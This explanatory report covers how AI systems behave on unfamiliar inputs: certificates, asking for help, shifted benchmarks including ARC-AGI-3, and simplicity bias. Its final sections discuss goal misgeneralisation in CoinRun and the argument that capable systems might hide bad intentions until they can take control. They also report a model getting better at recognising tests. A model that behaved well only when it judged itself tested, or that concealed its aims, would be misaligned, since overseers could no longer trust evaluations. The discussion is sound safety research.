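Suppose there are ten classes and inputs are single numbers. The familiar density is a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a standard deviation of 2. At an input of 4, the confidence can be at most 10.4%, even if the classifier itself is completely certain. Between 3 and 5, it is at most 15.8%. Farther out, the limit approaches 10%, the same as a blind guess, so confidence cannot keep rising as it does in ordinary ReLU networks.

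*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) instead uses interval bounds, the simplest method from formal verification. If the bounds prove that no class's logit in a ten-class network can exceed another's by more than 0.5 within a small ball of inputs, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5)), or about 15%, throughout that ball. Randomised smoothing can provide a similar limit for larger networks, using a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise) to clean up the noisy copies of the input before the classifier processes them.

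These certificates prove that confidence stays low within a small ball around a particular input, so an attacker can't make the system confident about that input by slightly changing a few pixels. They do not prove that confidence is low on other novel inputs, or that an input with high confidence is familiar. Meinke and Hein's limit also covers inputs far from the training images, but only as its density models measure distance. If a novel photograph is close to the training images by that measure, the limit is too weak to help.

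### Asking for help

Once a system has flagged an input as unfamiliar, it needs a safe way to respond. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda written at the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut argues that AI systems should ask a human for help in unfamiliar situations and act cautiously until help arrives. This requires less human attention than constant supervision, but the system has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar.

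Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall, a case of goal misgeneralisation. At each step, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask the mentor against a baseline that asked at random at the start of a level.

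Two sophisticated detectors, one that combined several networks and one that learned a boundary around familiar data, did not beat the baseline. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those in the usual image tests. The two best methods were very simple. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action was low, which is the top-class score again. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step.

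The second method works because failed attempts last longer than successful ones. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking for help at each step, it asks in 39% of levels that it finishes in 50 steps, but in 99% of levels where it is still wandering after 500. Plaut notes that this helps only because running to the wall does no damage. If touching it killed the agent, many requests would come too late. He describes even the best results as moderate, and the detailed paper was still under review when he summarised them.

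Language models can also abstain. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools, and had another language model judge the results. Instructions to quit if the model could not rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. However, the researchers did not compare these instructions with a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the gain.

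A separate study of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions found that the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer helps predict whether that answer is right. In models trained for chat, this probability does not match how often the answers are right, but it can still be used to rank them by how likely they are to be right. For example, if right answers always get 0.9 and wrong ones always get 0.8, a threshold of 0.85 separates them, even though the true success rates are 100% and 0%.

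### An algorithm with a guarantee

Plaut and colleagues also proved a theorem about asking for help when mistakes can be permanent. They illustrate the problem with a choice between two unknown actions, where one brings a reward of 1 at every later step and the other brings 0 forever. Trial and error can't solve this, because the agent learns which action is bad only by taking it, but a mentor can demonstrate the right one.

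The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but it queries the mentor when the current state is too far from familiar states. Over T steps, both the number of queries and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than T. If the number of queries grew as 10√T, for example, the agent would query the mentor on 10% of the first 10,000 steps and 1% of the first million.

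The limit on lost reward also limits the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe in the first half of a T-step run reduces the agent's reward by at least 1 at every later step. If it happens with probability p, the expected loss is at least p · T/2. Since the total loss grows more slowly than T, p must approach zero as T increases. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it does not rule out catastrophes that the mentor would also cause. It also concerns long runs and may be weak for short ones.

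The proof assumes that advice carries over to similar situations, which Plaut calls local generalisation. One way to write this is that using the mentor's advice for state x′ in state x costs at most

L · d(x, x′)

compared with the mentor's own choice for x. This is a form of the second and third premises of the smoothness argument. The right action has to change slowly in its consequences, and the distance has to track what matters for safety. The agent does not have to assume that every new state is close to a known one, because it measures the distance and asks for help if it is too large. But the algorithm needs exact distances, which Plaut acknowledges is unrealistic.

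Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a bad measure of similarity. Choosing a measure that puts the two spots far apart would require knowing about the jump. He also points out that smoothness assumptions handle close calls poorly. Two cars that miss each other by a few centimetres are in almost the same situation as two that collide, yet only the collision is irreparable.

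In a later theorem, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with a safe fallback action. At each step, the agent either uses its trained policy or abstains, which always earns 0. The trained policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar states, and its reward can't fall suddenly as states become less familiar. As in SafeOpt, this limits how much the policy can lose in an untried state near a familiar one. The algorithm tries the policy in states within a limited distance of familiar ones and learns where to stop. It explores farther when the run is longer, because it has more time to benefit from what it learns. It therefore allows limited losses, unlike SafeOpt, which aims never to try anything unsafe. The theorem also assumes that states arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which does not hold if the agent's actions affect which states come next.

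### False alarms and unsafe stops

When novel inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the detector from the first example processes a million photographs, of which one in 1,000 is novel. It catches 600 of the 1,000 novel photographs but flags 49,950 familiar ones, so only about 1.2% of its alarms are correct. A person spending one minute on each alarm would need more than 840 hours to check them all, and the detector would still miss the other 400 novel photographs. People who see about 80 false alarms for every correct one may also stop checking carefully.

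Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes impractical when there are too many systems per supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy systems in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to deploy them unsupervised. A developer under that pressure can change the threshold to get fewer alarms, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

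Stopping can be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a surgical robot that freezes halfway through an incision may harm the patient. Handing over to a person also takes time. If the driverless shuttle is travelling at 6 m/s and its supervisor needs five seconds to understand the situation, it covers 30 metres before anyone takes control. The shuttle could brake in the meantime, but if ice on the road triggered the detector, braking hard may cause a skid.

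Liaw and Plaut's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that abstaining is safe in every state. In practice, engineers have to show that the fallback works in the situations the main system was not prepared for.

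## What benchmarks of shifted and novel data measure

Developers can also test a system on unfamiliar inputs directly. Researchers have built many benchmarks for this, with tasks that differ from the training data in a chosen way. A score measures average performance under the shift that the benchmark's designers chose. It is weaker evidence about performance under other shifts, and it can mislead if the system's training data already contained tasks similar to the benchmark's.

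### Collecting ImageNet a second time

The mildest of these shifts was unintended. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They drew new pictures from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When they repeated CIFAR-10 in a similar way, the best model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

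Chance can't explain drops this large, since a test of 10,000 photographs measures a model's accuracy to within about a point. The more accurate models lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 to 1.7. This is evidence against overfitting to the test set. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for almost a decade, and the newest models had been through the most tuning, so overfitting should have hurt them most.

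Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. Few people would think to write into a specification how strictly to filter the photographs, yet this changed accuracy by about ten points.

### Fog, new cameras and other hospitals

Other benchmarks change the inputs on purpose. ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C apply synthetic corruptions, such as fog and random noise, to test photographs. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in odd poses and settings. WILDS collects datasets with shifts from real applications. Its wildlife test photographs come from camera traps in places that supplied no training images. Its satellite test images date from 2016 to 2018, while the training images end in 2013. Its test tissue samples come from a hospital absent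 from the training data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on shifts of these kinds. On most of the shifts, a model's accuracy on unshifted data predicted its accuracy on the shifted data. The two rose together along a line that accounted for 99% of the variation between models under synthetic fog and 98% on the satellite images. Older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks. More training data from the same source, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

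The line is straight when both accuracies go through Φ⁻¹, the conversion to standard deviations used in randomised smoothing. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why it appears, with two classes whose inputs each form a round, normally distributed cloud in many dimensions. A linear classifier's accuracy depends on how many standard deviations lie between the centre of a cloud and the decision boundary. If a shift moves the centres to 0.7 times their former distance from each other and also pushes them in a random direction, every classifier ends up with about 0.7 times its former number of standard deviations. The push barely affects accuracy because, in high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one along which the classifier separates the classes. An accuracy of 84% (one standard deviation) falls to 76%, and an accuracy of 97.7% (two) falls to 92%.

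Unlike the bounds on average error, which are usually very loose, the line predicts accuracy on the shifted data even when it is well below accuracy on the original data. But fitting the line requires labelled examples of the shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reduces that need by measuring how often pairs of models agree on the shifted data, which requires no labels. The risk is that the models might all agree on the same mistake.

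The random push also has to be unrelated to the classifier. If an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the classifiers, two with the same ordinary accuracy can differ widely in accuracy after the push. Similar gaps can occur without an adversary. On the WILDS tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one, so a hospital could not have used ordinary accuracy to choose between them. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue.

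Random noise that is independent in every pixel also breaks the pattern on CIFAR-10. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation between models under this noise, but for 93% when the noise varied across the image as real photographs do. This fits the simple model, in which the line breaks down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size.

### Why plain training was hard to beat

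If accuracy on shifted data follows ordinary accuracy, the best way to prepare for a shift may be to train a better ordinary model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached a similar conclusion. Researchers had proposed many special methods for learning from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then predicting in a domain absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on DomainBed, a common test they built with seven datasets. Carefully tuned plain training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error, matched the best published results across the datasets.

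Earlier comparisons had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing a method's settings. Choosing settings is easy to get wrong. If a developer tries 20 settings and keeps the one that scores best in the "unseen" domain, the developer has used that domain to build the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

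### Benchmarks without the cue that misleads

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks don't change misleading cues, such as the desert behind a camel, in a way that would hurt a model that relies on them. On their account, the results above don't show that such cues matter little in practice. If models relied on the cues and the benchmarks did change them in that way, the models that exploited them best would have the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest shifted accuracy, and the line would slope downwards.

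*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of a harmful shift. The right answer depends on a shape, but a colour also agrees with it 98% of the time in training and only 2% of the time in the shifted data. A model with plain training relied on the colour, and its accuracy fell from nearly 99% on unshifted data to about 14% on shifted data. A model that could use only the shape scored about 85% on both, so choosing between the two by their accuracy on unshifted data would have selected the one that failed after the shift.

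Real data contain such cues too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It could then miss undiagnosed patients, who most needed it. A test at a second hospital wouldn't reveal this problem if that hospital also took its images after treatment.

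Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a cue, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They found that most of the datasets they audited from DomainBed and WILDS still show accuracy on the line. They advise researchers to prefer benchmarks that don't, and to stop averaging results across datasets. To find more such benchmarks, they suggest looking for events that changed the cues naturally, such as a pandemic.

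Average accuracy can hide failures even within one dataset. Suppose a shifted test has 700 images in which the usual cue still helps and 300 in which it misleads. Model A gets 75% of the first group and 60% of the second right, or 70.5% overall. Model B relies more on the cue and gets 90% and 40%, or 75% overall. B has the higher average, though it is much worse on the 300 images where the cue misleads. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for subsets on which better models do worse, and found some that made up more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search will turn up a few images by chance, but they report that the subsets have a coherent meaning, which chance wouldn't produce.

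Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data and irrelevant features are also enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions. To fit mislabelled examples exactly, a model has to use irrelevant features, which may behave differently in the new data.

A benchmark can be useful even when accuracy on its shifted data follows a linear trend with accuracy on data like the training set. If a company's satellite images will differ from its training images only in region and year, the WILDS satellite benchmark is a reasonable test, and standard training is a sensible choice. The benchmark can't show that a model would still work if a cue it learned in training began to predict the opposite label. Few developers know in advance which kind of shift they will face.

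When a cue reverses, the most effective remedy seems to be data in which it has already reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested several methods on coloured digits. The colour pointed towards the right answer in two domains and strongly away from it in the third, where every standard method did badly. Adding another domain in which the colour pointed towards the right answer, but less reliably, left worst-case performance far below typical performance. Adding a domain in which the colour pointed away from the right answer made the gap much smaller.

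Specialised training methods can now beat standard training by wide margins on such tests. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains of 38.9 points on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, and 49.5 points on CelebA, a set of face images. But the method uses a few unlabelled images from the new domain, which developers don't have for a shift they haven't encountered. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trains vision-language models on many different misleading cues. The models improved on kinds of cue they hadn't seen, but they lost accuracy on ordinary images, and the loss grew with the share of misleading examples in the training set.

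### Whether the model has already seen the test

A sketch of a chair is novel to a network trained only on photographs, but probably not to one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) makes this objection to DomainBed, whose definition of an unseen domain doesn't account for pretraining on other images, which may leak information about the test domain.

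Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. On satellite images, the two accuracies followed the same line as for models trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs they followed a different one. The researchers suspect that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with a new camera trap but not with satellites, which always look straight down. If so, a large training set helps with a shift to the extent that it already contains similar data. The score alone can't distinguish this from generalisation to data unlike any in the training set. To find out which it is, developers would have to remove everything resembling the test from the training data, retrain and compare, which is very expensive for the largest models.

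The ARC-AGI puzzles show how far training data can overlap with a test designed to be novel. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. The designers kept the test puzzles private and made each one different, so that memorising answers wouldn't help. However, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that developers can get around this by generating millions of similar puzzles and training on the solutions, until almost any test puzzle is close to one in the training data. The Foundation sent puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark, and the model's reasoning referred to the colour that ARC-AGI uses for each number. The prompt didn't include this colour code, so ARC-AGI material was evidently well represented in the model's training data.

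Repeated testing may also have raised scores. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that competitions over four years allowed about 10,000 evaluations, and that the benchmark's designers suspect this led to overfitting. However, Recht and colleagues found no sign of such overfitting on ImageNet.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test built for novelty

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The 110 private games mostly use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first attempt.

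The score depends on how few actions a system uses as well as whether it succeeds, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the system finished 60% of the games. If a strong human player needs 10 actions for a level and the system needs 20, the system earns (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. The official test stops a system at five times the typical human number of actions.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 0.37% for a different model, a figure from the paper's first version.) In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These results come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. It is deliberately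 minimal, and between turns the model keeps only the notes it has written.

On the same day, ARC Prize reported that Astra had scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Many reports nevertheless compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored on the Standard harness.

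Sol also does much better with such features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with them. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes only a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if developers report them along with the cost. The 99.9% is therefore legitimate, and it is the more relevant result for someone who will run Astra with those features. For measuring progress since March, 62.7% is the figure to compare with 0.50%.

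Hand-built harnesses raise a different problem. Researchers developed one on a few public games, and in doing so did part of the generalising themselves. With that harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is strong evidence that recent models can work out rules they haven't met. It is less certain how novel the games still were, because the format had been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check with Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move on a puzzle with common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern would fit training on similar games but doesn't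 prove it, and the same question arises for Astra.

ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Some also offer an undo button or several lives, so a player can learn which move is fatal by making it. An agent can't learn this way when mistakes are irreversible, and a perfect score wouldn't show that it can tell when an action is too risky to try.

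### What a clean test record can support

Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of about

3 / n.

A system that handles a million requests a day could have this record and still fail up to 300 times a day. Developers would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the developers repair the fault and run the same 10,000 tests again, a clean result no longer supports the original limit, because they have fitted the system to those tests.

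The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 video frames come from 100 drives, a model might succeed or fail on all the frames from a drive together, since the weather and the road barely change. In that case there are effectively only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

The limit applies only to the distribution the tests came from. On the original ImageNet test, the best model's accuracy had a 95% confidence interval of 82.5% to 83.2%. That interval was valid for photographs like the original ones, but the model scored 72.2% when Recht and colleagues repeated the collection with new photographs.

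Under covariate shift, developers can sometimes scale the limit on the failure rate to fit a new distribution. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common there as in the tests, the limit rises at most tenfold, from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. But a system might fail whenever a scene contains an overturned lorry. If one test scene in 100,000 contains one, a set of 10,000 tests would include no such scene about 90% of the time, and the system could pass every test. On a road where an accident has just happened, overturned lorries could be thousands of times as common as in the tests, and the scaled limit would be too high to be useful. The limit can't be scaled at all if the new distribution includes a kind of input that the test distribution excludes, because no multiplier would be large enough.

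## Whether training examples determine how a model behaves in new situations

Many functions can fit the same training examples, and a model's behaviour on kinds of input that the tests left out depends on which one it has learned. Training is more likely to produce some of these functions than others, but researchers disagree about whether this bias makes good behaviour in training a reliable sign of good behaviour in new situations.

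The dispute is strongest over future AI systems that might be far more capable than people. Some participants expect training to find roughly the simplest rule that fits the data. They argue that training on billions of examples of good behaviour is unlikely to produce a rule such as "behave well until 2030", because that rule has to fit every example and also include an exception. Sceptics reply that several simple rules can fit the same data, and that the intended one may not be the simplest for a network. Some also argue that a system's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good conduct.

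### Why networks favour simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that simple functions get far more than their share of these settings. The procedure that turns weights into a function is short: put the numbers into the network and run it on every input. Most functions have no such short description. For procedures of this kind, an earlier theory predicts that random settings mostly produce simple results. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) applies this prediction to the probability P(f) that random weights produce the function f:

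P(f) ≤ 2^(−a · K(f) − b).

K(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit.

There are 256 possible rules that assign yes or no to each of eight inputs. One of them assigns no to every input, while 70 assign yes to exactly four. If a random network is equally likely to produce any number of yeses from zero to eight, the always-no rule has a probability of 1 in 9. The 70 four-yes rules have the same probability combined, so each has a probability of 1 in 630 on average. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews calculations that found this kind of bias in very simple networks. Among rules with equally many yeses, random networks are also more likely to produce regular patterns than irregular ones.

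The preference seems to persist through training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a study that estimated how likely a randomly sampled network is to compute each function, given that it fits all the training data. These estimates correlated well with the probability that ordinary training finds each function.

This is evidence for a bias towards simplicity, though much of it comes from tiny yes-or-no tasks. Other work cited in the 2019 paper found that infinitely wide networks favour functions that are robust to changes in the input. That supports the first premise of the smoothness argument as a tendency, but it gives no upper bound on how steep any particular network can be.

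### A theorem about the simplest fitting rule

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee based on this idea. The researchers first trained an image generator on small pictures of circles. Each picture showed a large or small circle, in red or blue, on a light or dark background. The training pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations. These were a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The generator then produced accurate pictures of the other four, which differ from the starting one in two or three attributes.

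In a simpler version, the researchers trained a small network to return points in three dimensions unchanged. The training points all lay near four corners of a cube, but the network was also correct near the other four. The researchers then trained about 110 more networks, nearly all to be correct near the first four corners and wrong near the rest. These networks consistently had larger weights, so the rule that generalised was also the simplest by that measure.

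The theorem covers training that minimises

average error on the training data + λ · R,

where R is a measure of complexity chosen beforehand, such as the sum of the squared weights, and λ is how much it counts. It assumes that the true rule is simpler, by at least Δ, than any other rule that fits the training distribution equally well. The extra error on the new distribution then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Part of the limit is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap means that this part needs about four times as many examples.

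A second theorem allows rivals that are almost as simple as the true rule, but only if their parameters are also almost the same. If a rival's complexity exceeds the true rule's by 0.5, its parameters can be at most 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, away from the true rule's. This leaves very little room for a rule that is nearly as simple but behaves differently.

Both theorems assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, and they apply to models with few parameters relative to the number of examples. As stated, they also exclude cases where two different parameter settings compute the same function and are equally complex. Swapping two hidden neurons in an ordinary network produces such a pair. Ge and colleagues expect a modest extension to cover these cases.

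The most important assumption is that the true rule is the simplest one, and the training data can't confirm it. Suppose the researchers had wanted a network that returns points unchanged near the first four corners but flips them near the four new ones. The training data would have been identical, so the network would still have learned to return every point unchanged, and it would have been wrong at all four new corners.

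### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary tests. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

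This is compatible with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. Their models differed widely in accuracy on ordinary data, but these 50 were nearly equal, so their differences on shifted data reflect only the scatter around the line.

The scatter depended on the shift, and was only 0.3 points when the images were brightened. On ObjectNet, the networks' accuracies were also close together, but any two gave different answers on 51% of the photographs, compared with about 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Low accuracy explains some of this disagreement, because two networks that both misclassify a photograph can give different wrong answers.

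Extra training data reduced the variation between classifiers but did not eliminate it. Classifiers first trained on 300 million other images averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera used in training but differed clearly on images from a fifth type.

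The 50 classifiers all did badly on pixelated images, to a broadly similar degree, so training had determined much of their behaviour. But the developers hadn't chosen the remaining differences and couldn't see them in the usual test.

### Running past the coin

A classifier that fails on new inputs usually just gives wrong answers, but an agent can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in the game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin at the right-hand end.

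When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin. They then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept running through it every time, so "keep going right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

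The agent's score alone would have misleadingly suggested partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, since an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across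 quite a large area.

### When the simple rule is not the intended one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from Bayesian statistics to explain how a simple, unintended rule can win. With n examples, each rule gets a score of approximately

n · E + C · log n,

where E is its average error on the data and C is its complexity. The rule with the lower score is more probable.

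Suppose the unintended rule's error is 0.01 higher than the intended rule's and its complexity is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the intended rule gains 10 points for accuracy but loses 69 for complexity, so the unintended rule scores higher. With 10,000 examples, the intended rule gains 100 and loses 92, so in this case more data is enough to make it score higher.

In CoinRun, however, going right earned as much reward in training as seeking the coin. When two rules have the same error, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one, because the log n term grows. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere gives the simpler rule a higher error, and since n grows much faster than log n, with enough data that error outweighs the rule's simplicity. The formula describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, so it gives only a possible explanation of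 what happened in CoinRun.

Simplicity also depends on the learner. A person finds "get the coin" as simple as "go right", but a network that sees only pixels has to recognise a coin anywhere on the screen to follow the first rule. The second needs little more than a constant preference for one direction. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice could be wrong only relative to what the designers intended.

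### Whether skill carries over further than good conduct

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that the CoinRun pattern will recur in much more capable systems. He reasons that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, but nothing comparable moves its aims towards the ones its developers intended. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct an aim that matches the intended one only in training, because that aim causes no failures there.

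Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire. Human skills later extended to landing on the Moon, but the aim of reproducing did not extend in the same way, and people invented contraception. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good conduct does not.

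Critics answer that evolution could not reward a wish for genetic fitness, because early humans had no such concept. Developers train models on text full of human values and can penalise bad behaviour when they see it. The review also discusses Quintin Pope's objection that human abilities rose suddenly because people could pass on ideas. AI systems already learn from accumulated human knowledge, so he expects no comparable jump. The review replies that progress also depends on judging which ideas are sound and building on them, and that AI systems might still gain much from getting better at this.

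Others claim that good conduct generalises further than skill. Someone who thinks fraud is wrong can often recognise it in a new financial product long before they could design such a product. The CoinRun agent is weak evidence against this claim, because the reward was its only source of information about what its designers wanted. The review is mostly pessimistic, but it suggests that the two claims partly rest on different assumptions about how closely people supervise the system.

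Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take control, but what matters is how it behaves once it could succeed. A common reply is that AI systems improve gradually, so failures should appear on a small scale first. This is the smoothness argument with capability as the input. It would fail if systems learned to hide bad intentions at some level of ability, because researchers could then study only the systems they caught, which may differ from the ones they missed.

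### Broadening the training situations

The CoinRun results suggest training on a wider range of situations as a practical remedy. For a language model, these could include rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, with the irrelevant details varied. This is probably worth doing, but developers have to know what to vary. In CoinRun, somebody had noticed that the coin was always on the right. Thirty independent yes-or-no features can combine in about a billion ways. The circle experiment suggests that training need not cover every combination, but it involved only three attributes and a very simple rule.

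Broader training may also make a model better at recognising tests, which participants in the debate report happened when Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model can tell tests from real use, the rules "behave well" and "behave well in tests" earn the same score on every test, just as seeking the coin and going right did. More tests can't separate the two rules if the model recognises all of them as artificial. Developers would need test situations that the model can't distinguish from real ones, or evidence of how it behaves in actual use.

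### What a certificate would require

To turn the preference for simplicity into a certificate, its supporters would need a measure of simplicity that matches what training favours. They would have to prove that the intended rule is simpler than every harmful rule that fits the data, and that training finds it. They would also need a limit on harm for every input, whereas the theorems of Ge and colleagues limit only average error. Measuring the complexity of the intended rule requires an exact statement of it. That statement could also serve as a specification for formal verification, though current tools couldn't check a large model against it.

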